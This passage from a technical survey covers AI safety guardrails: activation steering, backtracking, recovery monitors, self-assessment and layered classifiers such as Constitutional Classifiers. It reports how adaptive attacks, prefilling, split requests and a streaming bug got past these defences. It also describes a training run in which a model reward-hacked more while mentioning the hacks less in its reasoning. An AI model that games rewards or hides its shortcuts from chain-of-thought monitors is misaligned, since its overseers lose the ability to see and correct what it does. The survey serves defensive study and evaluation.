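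| 0.1 | 0.1% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

Tran and colleagues chose 0.01 for their main tests and say the model kept its abilities. This holds for MMLU, but the GSM8K score fell by almost half even at the weakest setting. Three other activation methods lowered it by a similar amount on this model, so the cause may be something all four methods share rather than the strength of the barrier. GSM8K scores on the other three models changed little.

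Testing with standard attacks also makes BarrierSteer look stronger than it is. On Gemma-2-9B, standard attacks never succeeded against it, but adaptive attacks succeeded 53% of the time on average, with wide variation between training runs.

An ordinary barrier allows the system to come as close to the boundary as it likes. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, try to keep it at least a set distance away. Let $g$ be the clearance, which is how far a toxicity score is below its limit, and let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest clearance allowed. Their barrier Lyapunov function is a penalty that grows without limit as $g$ approaches $\varepsilon$:

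$$V(g)=\ln\frac{g}{g-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the penalty is 0.41 at a clearance of 0.3 and 2.4 at 0.11. The controller must reduce the penalty whenever the clearance is below a chosen level, such as 0.3. This keeps the penalty finite, so the clearance stays above 0.1.

Singh and colleagues simulated this on a tiny transformer that processes only two tokens. Over 150 trials, the median closest approach to the limit was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier. No trial crossed the limit, but 1.3% came closer than the 0.1 margin the theorem guarantees. The theorem assumes continuous correction, while a computer corrects in steps, which the researchers suspect explains the breaches.

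The theorem also does not cover prompts that start inside the margin, or that start near it and move towards it too quickly. These could well include harmful requests.

### PID Steering

PID controllers, which are common in industry, combine three terms. The proportional term responds to the current error. Suppose a heater supplies 1 kilowatt for each degree the room is below 21 °C, and the room needs 2 kilowatts to hold its temperature. The room settles at 19 °C, where the heater supplies those 2 kilowatts. It can't stay at 21 °C, because the heater would supply nothing there. This two-degree gap is called a steady-state error.

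The integral term adds up past errors, so the heat keeps increasing until the room reaches 21 °C. By then the accumulated correction may be large enough to overheat the room. The derivative term limits this by reducing the heat when the temperature is rising quickly.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply these terms across the layers of a language model. Let $r_k$ be the difference between the average activations on two sets of examples at layer $k$. The push at that layer is

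$$u_k=P\,r_k+I\,(r_0+r_1+\dots+r_{k-1})+D\,(r_k-r_{k-1}),$$

where the numbers $P$, $I$ and $D$ set the size of the proportional, integral and derivative terms.

They argue that common steering methods, including activation addition and directional ablation, are proportional controllers and so leave a steady-state error when a disturbance keeps pushing the activations away from the target. To test this, they measured how much of the initial average error remained at later layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and of an untrained network with 150 layers. With proportional steering alone, the error levelled off above zero. The integral term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, which the derivative term reduced. In their proof, the integral term cancels only the part of the disturbance that steering can counteract.

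However, the "error" in this method is an average over training examples. The engineer computes $u_k$ once, and in activation addition the software adds it to every response without measuring that response. Feedback happens while the engineer is building the vectors. In the sequential version of the method, the engineer steers the training examples at one layer, measures the average gap at the next, and uses that gap to choose the next push. A heating company could similarly improve its timer settings by testing them in 100 houses, but each new house would still run on a timer, without a thermostat to measure its temperature.

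An average can also hide errors in individual responses. If half the responses are 3 units below the target and half are 3 units above it, the average error is zero, so none of the three terms makes a correction.

The proportional label fits directional ablation better. If $\hat r$ is a vector of length 1 along the chosen direction, the method computes

$$h'=h-(\hat r^\top h)\,\hat r.$$

The direction of this correction is fixed, but its size depends on the current activation, so it is feedback on the live response. Unlike the band correction, it always brings the reading to zero, even when the original reading was acceptable.

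Nguyen and colleagues tested PID Steering on 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. They added the integral and derivative terms to Mean-AcT, an existing method that calculates its vectors one layer at a time and adds them at a fixed strength. A classifier and a larger language model each scored the results. The table also gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is higher when the model predicts ordinary writing less well.

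| Model and method | Toxic, according to the classifier | Toxic, according to the language model | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, no steering | 4.17% | 13.42% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| Gemma2-2B, Mean-AcT | 0.68% | 3.23% | 14.92 | 51.8% |
| Gemma2-2B, PID Steering | 0.51% | 2.90% | 15.22 | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B, no steering | 5.80% | 15.00% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| Llama3-8B, Mean-AcT | 1.21% | 5.09% | 9.83 | 64.2% |
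| Llama3-8B, PID Steering | 0.72% | 4.36% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

PID Steering cut toxicity about eightfold as measured by the classifier, but only three- to fivefold as measured by the language model. Most of the reduction came from Mean-AcT, and the further improvement on Gemma is within the reported variation between runs. Steering also made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The method appears to produce somewhat better fixed vectors, but these results are not evidence for feedback on individual responses.

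### Feedback from a moving robot arm

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested a PID controller that measures live behaviour. Their main model, OpenVLA, controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They chose ten neurons associated with movement and tried to make the arm move higher or faster in simulation. One method held those neurons at a fixed value throughout the task. The PID controller instead measured the arm's height or speed at every step and adjusted the neurons according to the gap from the target.

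They also trained a controller with reinforcement learning, rewarding it both for producing the desired movement and for finishing the task. The table gives averages over four sets of tasks, with the constant method at its strongest setting.

| Control | Tasks completed when steering height | Tasks completed when steering speed | Average height | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71.4% | 71.4% | 0.79 m | 14.2 cm/s |
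| Constant push | 27.4% | 1.8% | 0.76 m | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID | 71.0% | 72.5% | 0.79 m | 14.3 cm/s |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.9% | 76.1% | 0.79 m | 14.2 cm/s |

The strong constant push ruined most of the tasks. In one, the arm lifted a mug so high that it hit the top of the microwave it was meant to go into. The PID controller avoided such failures, but it barely changed the arm's average height or speed, although the speed target was 30 cm/s. Because the averages include time spent gripping objects, the researchers also measured how far the arm's speed exceeded 20 cm/s when it was moving quickly. This result was also almost the same as with no steering, so the controller preserved performance on these tasks largely because it had little effect on the arm's movement.

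A second set of tasks provides better evidence for feedback. The PID controller increased a measure of how high the arm stayed, and for how long, by almost as much as the constant push did. With the controller, the arm completed 46% of those tasks, compared with 12.5% under the constant push and 40% without steering. For speed, the controller raised the average from 16.9 to 18.9 cm/s without reducing the number of completed tasks. The constant push raised it to 25.2 cm/s, but the arm completed only 14.9% of the tasks.

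The reinforcement learning controller completed more tasks than the unsteered model, but it had received extra training on each task and a reward for completing it, so the improvement doesn't show how much the feedback contributed. The controller also steered less when steering interfered with the task. This is reasonable for a preference about speed, but a safety limit has to hold even if that makes the task fail.

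### What the guarantees cover

The band correction guarantees that a probe's reading at a given layer ends up inside the band. The barrier methods give similar guarantees for a learned barrier or a toxicity score. None of these methods guarantees that the text is harmless, because each controls only an estimate of harm.

In the two-dimensional example, the probe's reading was $3x+4y$, with a limit of 5. Suppose the actual harm is $4x+3y$, with the same limit, because the training examples were slightly unrepresentative. The corrected activation $(1.4,\,0.2)$ has a reading of exactly 5, but its actual harm is 6.2. The activation $(3,\,-1)$ also has a reading of 5, so the software leaves it alone, although its actual harm is 9. An attacker who finds a prompt that produces such an activation can get a harmful answer without violating the guarantee. BarrierSteer's failures under adaptive attack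 are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

A margin can compensate for error in the sensor if that error has a known limit. Singh and colleagues show that if the controller uses an approximation that is always within 0.04 of the intended classifier, a margin of 0.1 on the approximation leaves a margin of at least 0.06 on the classifier. The limit must hold for every possible activation, so an average error from a test set isn't enough. The classifier itself may also be wrong about what is harmful.

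Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies to the model's internal representations, depends on the barriers having learned the right property, and doesn't provide a worst-case limit for generated text. The remaining layers and the decoder still affect which token comes out after the correction, so a designer who uses steering still has to test the finished responses.

Only someone who runs the model can steer it in these ways, because the software has to read and change its activations. As Herbster and colleagues note, users therefore can't steer a closed model this way through its API, although its provider could. The probe that screens traffic to Fable 5.1 reads activations in a real product, but it is used for detection rather than steering.

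The language-model experiments described here used either small simulations or open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. None measured steering in a product with real users, so they don't show how often it would make ordinary answers worse there. Tran and colleagues leave frontier models to future work, and Singh and colleagues have not yet tested their filter on a model the size of GPT-2.

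## Checking, rewriting and recovering after something has been written

Activation steering changes what a model is about to write. Once a harmful passage exists, the system can only delete it, counteract its effects or learn from it. The table orders these options by how much they undo.

| Option | What it undoes | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the draft and refuse | The whole draft | No answer |
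| Discard the draft and regenerate | The whole draft | A new answer, after a delay |
| Rewrite one passage | Only the harmful passage | The rest of the original answer |
| Take a recovery action | Some of the danger that earlier actions created | A task that continues on a safer course |
| Review the conversation later | Nothing in this response | The original answer |

### Discarding the draft

Refusing is the simplest choice, but it needlessly leaves the request unanswered when the harm came from an unlucky sample. A second draft may well be harmless, since the same prompt often got different verdicts on different runs in Larsen's tests.

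Regenerating also gives the filter another chance to miss something. Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful drafts and never flags a harmless one, and a jailbreak makes 95% of drafts harmful. If the system refuses after the first flag, 9.5% of these requests get a harmful answer. One retry raises that to 17.6%. If the system keeps trying until a draft passes, the share is

$$\frac{0.95\times0.1}{0.95\times0.1+0.05}\approx66\%.$$

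For an ordinary request with a 1% chance of a harmful draft, the risk that harmful output gets past the check stays at about 0.1% even with unlimited retries. A limit of one or two retries therefore keeps most of the benefit for ordinary users without giving an attacker unlimited attempts.

A model can also learn to discard its own drafts. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to produce a special reset token when an answer turns unsafe and then start again. The model can still read the discarded draft while it writes the new answer, which may help make that answer safer. The software deletes everything up to and including the reset token before returning the answer.

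The training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to continue unsafe openings with the reset token and a safe answer. A safety classifier picked openings long enough to be recognisably unsafe, and the training didn't reward the model for writing them. In the second, the model learned from pairs of answers. Resetting after an unsafe opening ranked above finishing the unsafe answer, and an ordinary safe answer ranked above one that abandoned a safe opening for something unsafe.

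On 1,033 harmful prompts, Llama-3-8B with resets gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a version that had the same two stages without resets. For Gemma-2-2B, resets lowered the rate from 10.8% to 6.1%. Llama reset on only 0.2% of the prompts after the first stage, but on 49.9% after the second.

Resets were far more frequent than failures in the version without resets, so many of them were probably false alarms, as the researchers acknowledge. On these prompts, users would have waited about a second longer for the first useful word, and the system produced about 12% less useful text per second. On ordinary tests, the models almost never reset.

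An operator can adjust this trade-off without retraining. Subtracting 5 from the reset token's score at each step divides its odds by about 150. This removed most of the delay and left the model about as safe as before. Subtracting 20 doubled the rate of unsafe answers.

### Rewriting one passage

If a model has written several pages of working code with one offensive comment, discarding all of it is wasteful. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue for replacing only the offending passage. Its model produces a marker, copies out the passage, produces a second marker and writes a replacement. Each safety policy has its own markers, so an operator can make one kind of correction less likely or switch it off. A medical researcher, for example, might not want the model to remove medical information.

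The BSAFE tests used prefilling attacks, including 100 examples created for the study in which the supplied text began helpfully and then turned toxic. Ordinary instruction-trained models continued with harmful text in 52% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 6% to 9% for the BSAFE versions.

Copying out the passage takes as long as writing it did, and the method's training examples made the model's ordinary answers worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, a later paper that shares several researchers with BSAFE, reports that a model trained on those examples won only 28.2% of comparisons against a standard instruction-trained model.

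The later method replaces the copying with two tokens, one for the type of violation and one for the number of tokens to delete. If a model writes a 12-token insult in the middle of a useful answer, it produces a token for toxicity and a token for "go back 12", then continues the answer. Separate software removes the 12 tokens from the text before it reaches the reader, but they stay in the model's context.

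The researchers also built better training examples by taking a good answer from the model being trained and inserting a harmful passage where it fitted the context. Because they had the original answer, they knew exactly how much the model should delete and how it should continue. A model trained this way won 49.4% of the same kind of comparisons.

Reinforcement learning then trained the model to deal with its own mistakes. Another language model, the critic, checks each response for violations, and its judgement determines the reward.

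| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Writes a violation and leaves it in | −1 |
| Deletes text that contained no violation | −0.5 |
| Deletes a violation and continues safely and usefully | +1 |
| Deletes a violation but continues badly | −0.2 |

These numbers determine how sure the model should be before it deletes something. Let $p$ be the probability that the latest passage is a violation, and suppose that corrections always succeed. Deleting the passage earns $p-0.5(1-p)$ on average, and leaving it earns $(1-p)-p$. Deleting is better when

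$$p>\frac{1.5}{3.5}\approx43\%.$$

That threshold may suit rude language, but it is high for instructions that could kill someone. Changing the penalty for an uncorrected violation from −1 to −10 would lower it to 12%, but would also cause more unnecessary deletions.

The researchers trained five Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The middle column shows models trained on the improved examples without reinforcement learning. Each range covers all five models.

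| Test | Ordinary model | Improved examples only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 24–28% | 14–17% | 1–2% |
| Harmful text inserted partway through an answer | 68–81% | 3–6% | 3–7% |
| Requests with a string of characters found by automated search | 65.6% | 6.6% | 4.7% |

Reinforcement learning helped most with plain harmful requests and made no clear difference when the attacker inserted the harmful text. An adaptive attack that also tried to suppress the backtracking tokens did no better than the ordinary search. The critic didn't have to be very accurate. When it was right 82% of the time instead of about 98%, harmful requests succeeded 2% to 4% of the time.

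Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics hardly changed. Such tests contain little sensitive material, so a model could delete harmless passages about medicine or crime and still score about the same.

### When backtracking fails

Backtracking doesn't help if the reader has already seen the text. In one experiment, blocking the backtracking tokens in a model trained to backtrack raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for an ordinary model. The trained model apparently still starts many harmful answers and relies on deleting them, so a product that shows each token as it is generated would expose those beginnings.

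The reward scheme may be partly responsible. A violation followed by a good correction earns the same reward as an answer with no violation, so the scheme favors prevention only slightly, because a correction may fail.

The software therefore has to hold some text back. If the display stays 50 tokens behind the model and the model deletes the last 80, the reader has already seen 30 of them. A designer could record the lengths of deleted passages during testing and choose a buffer long enough for nearly all of them. If the model generates 80 tokens a second, a 50-token buffer delays the text by about 0.6 seconds.

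The model also has to recognise its error. A jailbreak that gets a model to write something harmful may also stop it from recognising the text as harmful. Recognition is harder still when several harmless-looking paragraphs together explain something dangerous, because by the time the purpose is clear, the model has to backtrack through a lot of text. Training may not fix this, since the model learns only from violations that the critic detects.

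Backtracking works only if the provider controls decoding. Sel and colleagues assume that attackers can't use or suppress the special tokens, which is reasonable for a hosted service. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can block those tokens, or read the text before the software deletes it.

### Recovering from an unsafe situation

Deleting a draft doesn't help an agent whose earlier actions have created a danger, such as a car heading for an obstacle. For such cases, Pandya and colleagues designed a guardrail with a monitor, a fallback policy and a switching rule.

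Their monitor measures whether safety is still achievable. Let $\ell(s_t)$ be the safety margin in situation $s_t$ at time $t$, such as the distance from a car to the nearest obstacle or road edge. If $z$ is what the agent knows and $\pi$ is a way of choosing actions, the value of the situation is

$$V(z)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge0}\,\ell(s_t).$$

The formula finds the smallest margin the car would ever have under each way of acting, then takes the largest of these. If the value is negative, the car will crash or leave the road whatever the agent does. The monitor estimates the same quantity, written $Q(z,a)$, for the case where the agent first takes a proposed action $a$. If $Q(z,a)$ is above zero, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy replaces it with the action that has the highest $Q$.

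A shopping agent shows why the monitor has to look more than one step ahead. Suppose the cart contains five items at \$12 and five at \$8, for a total of \$100. The agent can remove five items before checkout, when the total must be at most \$50. Removing the five expensive items leaves \$40, so the best possible margin at checkout is \$10. The next table shows what happens if the agent removes cheap items first.

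| Cheap items removed | Cart total | Lowest total still possible at checkout | Best possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$100 | \$40 | \$10 |
| 1 | \$92 | \$44 | \$6 |
| 2 | \$84 | \$48 | \$2 |
| 3 | \$76 | \$52 | −\$2 |

The third removal makes success impossible, even though the agent can still remove two more items. Each removal lowers the total, so every step looks like progress. A monitor that only checks whether the total exceeds the budget at checkout will detect the failure too late, whereas one that estimates $Q$ can intervene before the third removal.

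Pandya and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to estimate $Q$ by trial and error in simulators. When the model drove a simulated car by itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85.2% for a controller given the exact positions of everything.

They then used the trained model as a guardrail around three other Llama agents and compared it with a monitor that could only stop the car. The stop-only monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because triggering it ended the simulation. This low rate is misleading because a real car would still have to leave the road safely. The agents reached the goal no more often with this monitor than without a guardrail.

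Adding a fallback policy to the stop-only monitor hardly helped, even when that policy drove well. The monitor had learned only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it handed over control too late for any action to prevent one. The guardrail with jointly trained parts did better because its monitor had learned how much time its fallback needed. A designer who adds a recovery procedure to an existing filter should therefore check that the filter triggers early enough for the procedure to work.

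The guardrail still had serious weaknesses. Its monitor overestimated what the fallback could do and detected only 56% of the cases in which recovery from a proposed action was going to fail.

In the shopping simulation, the guardrail kept seven of eight carts within budget, compared with five for the untrained version of the same model. GPT-4o also kept seven within budget without special training. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems reliably.

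A third test used a simulated driver who received written advice. The share of safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2% when the guardrail stepped in as needed. For a driver who followed only urgent-sounding advice, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and the guardrail learned to stress the danger and put its instruction in capitals. The researchers had given the guardrail the correct manoeuvre, so this test measured persuasion, not driving skill.

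All of these results depend on a simulator that can show, during training, which actions end badly. Pandya and colleagues note that many agent tasks have no such simulator. An assistant that negotiates a contract or edits a shared database would need either a simulator that predicts how people react or a short list of recovery actions written by hand, such as cancelling a booking within its refund period.

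### Reviewing the conversation afterwards

A review that starts after the response can't protect the person who received it, but it can use the complete text without keeping anyone waiting. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which Anthropic has used since June 2026.

After each of Claude's responses, the software adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation. The system still has its intermediate results for the conversation in memory, so the model doesn't have to process everything again and the assessment uses only a few extra tokens.

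On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so a harmful conversation that both overlook doesn't count as a miss.

A 1% false-positive rate is fine for sorting conversations but much too high for acting on each flag. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were harmful and these rates held, a million conversations would produce 78 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. This makes the priority score important, because it lets reviewers start with the most serious cases.

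The obvious objection to self-assessment is that the model judges its own output. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, accepts that small moderation models often misread context, but points out that they are isolated from whatever jailbreak worked on the main model. Self-assessment uses the same weights and the same conversation, so a jailbreak that worked when the model wrote the answer could also work when it reviews it.

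There is some reason to expect that the review will still catch things. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* reports that more capable models are better at detecting misuse. It also reports that frontier models lack "metacognitive coherence", meaning that a model may answer a request that it would call harmful if asked whether it was. Self-assessment consists of asking the model that question, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified.

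That is good evidence that the model's errors in answering and in reviewing aren't identical, but the 78% doesn't measure how much they overlap. The assessments cover both conversations in which Claude refused and ones in which it complied, and refused requests are easy to flag because the model has already detected the problem. O'Shei's objection is about the conversations in which Claude complied, so a designer should measure the miss rate on those separately and include attacks written to mislead the reviewer.

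Unlike a block, a later review gives an attacker no immediate sign that a phrasing failed.

### Acting on what the review finds

The findings can change how the system treats later messages, the account behind them, or all users' requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the quickest response, in which the software can add instructions to Claude's system prompt to steer its output if a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware. Anthropic also investigates patterns of violations and may take further measures against the account.

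Repeated flags on one user are much better evidence of harmful use than a single flag. Suppose a harmless user has 100 conversations and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag. The chance of five or more flags is about 0.3%. If another user's 100 conversations include ten harmful ones, and the review catches 78% of those, the chance of five or more flags is about 99%.

False flags on the same account are rarely independent. A toxicologist asks about poisons every day, and a classifier that wrongly flags one of those questions will probably flag others, so five flags may reflect only the user's job. A person should therefore read the flagged conversations before suspending anyone.

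Providers can also act against accounts too late to prevent harm. Zhang, Xia and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic disrupted a campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used its coding agent to try to break into roughly 30 organisations. Closing an account prevents its further use, but it can't undo an intrusion or stop the attackers from opening new accounts.

Retraining a classifier protects against other people who try the same method. Self-assessment has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers because it finds cases they missed. A classifier that learns only from cases it flagged gets no examples of its misses, so it may become more accurate on familiar attacks without learning anything about new ones.

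Random sampling rarely finds those misses. In the example with a million conversations, self-assessment would miss 22 harmful ones among about 990,000 unflagged ones. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would contain 0.02 of them on average, so reviewers would almost certainly find none. A company can get a better estimate by running a slower, stronger classifier on a much larger sample and asking people to check what it flags.

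None of these loops changes the response that started it. If an attack technique produces 200 harmful answers a day and the company needs ten days to find it, retrain the filter and release the new version, about 2,000 harmful answers go out before the release. Releasing the same filter in five days would prevent about 1,000 of them.

### When training spoils the sensor

A slow loop can also damage the measurement it relies on. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of monitoring as promising but possibly fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

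Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example of such damage. To estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small existing training run that wasn't part of any production model. The analysis looked at reward hacking, which means using a shortcut to earn a high score without doing the task as intended. As training continued, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

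A rough calculation shows how badly this could mislead a monitor that reads only the reasoning. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and their number rose by 26%, as the associated features did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The monitor would report a fall of about 10%, although hacking had become more common.

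In a comparable run after Google hid the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that direct training pressure on the reasoning taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. This was one small run, so the effect's size may differ in other models.

The same problem can arise whenever developers train a model against a sensor that they also use to supervise it. Training can reduce the harm, or it can teach the model to produce harm that the sensor misses, and the sensor's readings look the same in both cases. The critic in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* carries this risk, and so would self-assessment if a company rewarded the model for reporting no harm.

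A model trained against a classifier can learn to evade it. Developers can guard against this by keeping at least one other sensor, such as human review, out of training. If the classifier's alarms fall by 60% but human reviewers of a fixed sample of tasks find as many violations as before, the classifier has become worse at detecting harm and the model hasn't become safer.

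## Combining the placements and testing the whole system

No single safety measure catches everything, so companies usually place several in one pipeline. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this approach, called defence in depth, as having multiple protections so that a system can stay safe even if some fail. But an extra protection adds little if it fails in the same cases as the others.

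### When two filters miss the same cases

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, and either can block a request. If their errors are independent, 1% of harmful requests get past both, but if the second filter misses half of what the first one missed, 5% do. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a general formula for the share that both miss:

$$P=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

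Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if they are independent. In the example the square root equals 0.09, so a joint miss rate of 5% means a correlation of about 0.44.

Real filters can miss many of the same harmful actions. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of them harmful. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions, and 5.2% got past both, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and a judge, about the rate expected from independent errors.

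Yang converts such results into the number of independent filters that would perform equally well:

$$n=\frac{\ln P}{\ln g},$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, $\ln 0.052/\ln 0.105$ is about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of what an independent filter would have. The rules and a judge were worth about 2.1 filters. Using judges from different companies gave no clear advantage.

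Independence alone isn't enough. The rules missed 53% of harmful actions in a set about cloud services and other areas they weren't written for. Yang also didn't test the filters against an attacker who adapted to them.

A filter's accuracy when tested alone doesn't show how much it adds to other filters. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, their miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, if requests for human review count as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. A designer choosing a second filter should therefore test it on the first one's misses.

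### What happens to false positives

When either of two filters can block a request, their false-positive rates roughly add. Two filters that each block 0.1% of harmless requests block almost 0.2% together, or less if they tend to flag the same ones. Keeping the total at 0.1% means raising both thresholds, which makes each filter miss more harmful content. A fair test therefore compares a pair of filters with a single filter that has the same total false-positive rate.

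A cascade largely avoids this drawback. The first filter screens every request, the second checks only those the first flags, and the system blocks a request only if both flag it. However, if either filter misses a harmful request, the cascade lets it through. The table assumes independent errors and starts with two filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests and flag 1% of harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
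|---|---|---|
| Either filter can block | 1% | 1.99% |
| Both must agree | 19% | 0.01% |
| Both must agree, but the first has a lower threshold (misses 1%, flags 5%) | 10.9% | 0.05% |

The last row shows why a cascade's first filter should flag generously. Most of its false alarms cost only a second check.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented filters of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which combined an input classifier with a streaming output classifier, both designed to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model had written to match a constitution of allowed and forbidden content.

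The input classifier also learned to block requests that set up a code between the user and the model. The output classifier read only the answer, so a coded answer could have got past it.

After each token, the output classifier predicted whether the finished response would be harmful. Its training minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(y,p_t).$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the complete response is harmful and 0 if it isn't, $p_t$ is the prediction after $t$ tokens, and $T$ is the length of the response. The penalty $\ell$ is $-\ln p_t$ for a harmful response and $-\ln(1-p_t)$ for a harmless one, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. The first term, with weight $\lambda$, continues to train the classifier to predict ordinary text.

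During training, the researchers gradually replaced $p_t$ with the highest prediction so far. If the predictions for a harmless response are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, the last token counts as 0.9, and its penalty rises from 0.36 to 2.3. This matches how the product works, because the system can't undo a stop if the score later falls. The change doesn't fully answer Kavumba and colleagues' objection to this kind of training, because the harmless opening of a harmful response is still labeled harmful.

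Sharma and colleagues measured what the classifiers contributed on a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training or classifiers | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The output classifier therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that had got past the input classifier. Whether the two classifiers' errors were independent depends on how many attacks succeed when the output classifier is used alone. If 3.5% succeeded (a quarter of 14%), the errors would be independent. If only 1% succeeded, the output classifier's misses would overlap heavily with the input classifier's.

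That version, a prototype, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product. An improved version that guarded against chemical weapons misuse raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

### When the block comes too late

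A classifier can flag a harmful response too late, after the harmful part has already got through. Sharma and colleagues measured how often this happened in 10,000 recorded responses to attacks, of which the improved system blocked 96.7%. When the output classifier had blocked a response, they cut the text at the token that triggered the block, and a language model judged whether the text up to that point was already harmful.

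Blocking came too late in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. If every unblocked response was harmful, late blocks raised the failure rate from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

This test assumed that the text stops as soon as the output classifier flags a response. In the earlier tests of the prototype, a bug in the software that should have cut off flagged responses let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on nearly all questions in a subject, until the researchers traced the result to this bug.

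### Judging the answer together with the request

Further testing exposed a weakness in using two separate classifiers. Attackers could spread a request through harmless material so that the input classifier didn't detect it, then have the model disguise its answer. The output classifier received only the disguised answer, without the request to compare it with.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the request first, then scores the request and answer together as the answer is generated. The same classifier therefore provides feedforward before the first token and feedback after it.

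Paid outside testers looked for high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They found 13 in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 against the new exchange classifier. The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute, however, because it used a larger model to read the answers.

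### A cheap first stage and a probe

A cascade used a classifier about a third as large to screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to the larger one. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Updating the larger classifier had already reduced compute threefold, so screening contributed less than a further twofold reduction. The small classifier used 77% of the remaining compute because it had to read all traffic.

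Cunningham and colleagues then replaced it with a linear probe on the main model's activations. The model has already computed these, so the probe adds very little computation. In their example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

The probe also learns from labels for whole exchanges. If two responses share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, an ordinary training penalty would push the probe towards 50% throughout that opening. To prevent this, the researchers average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weight the penalty at each position by

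$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. If the opening of a harmful response scores −4 and a later passage scores 2, a position in the later passage gets about 400 times as much weight. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless response, the same rule concentrates the penalty on any false alarm.

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

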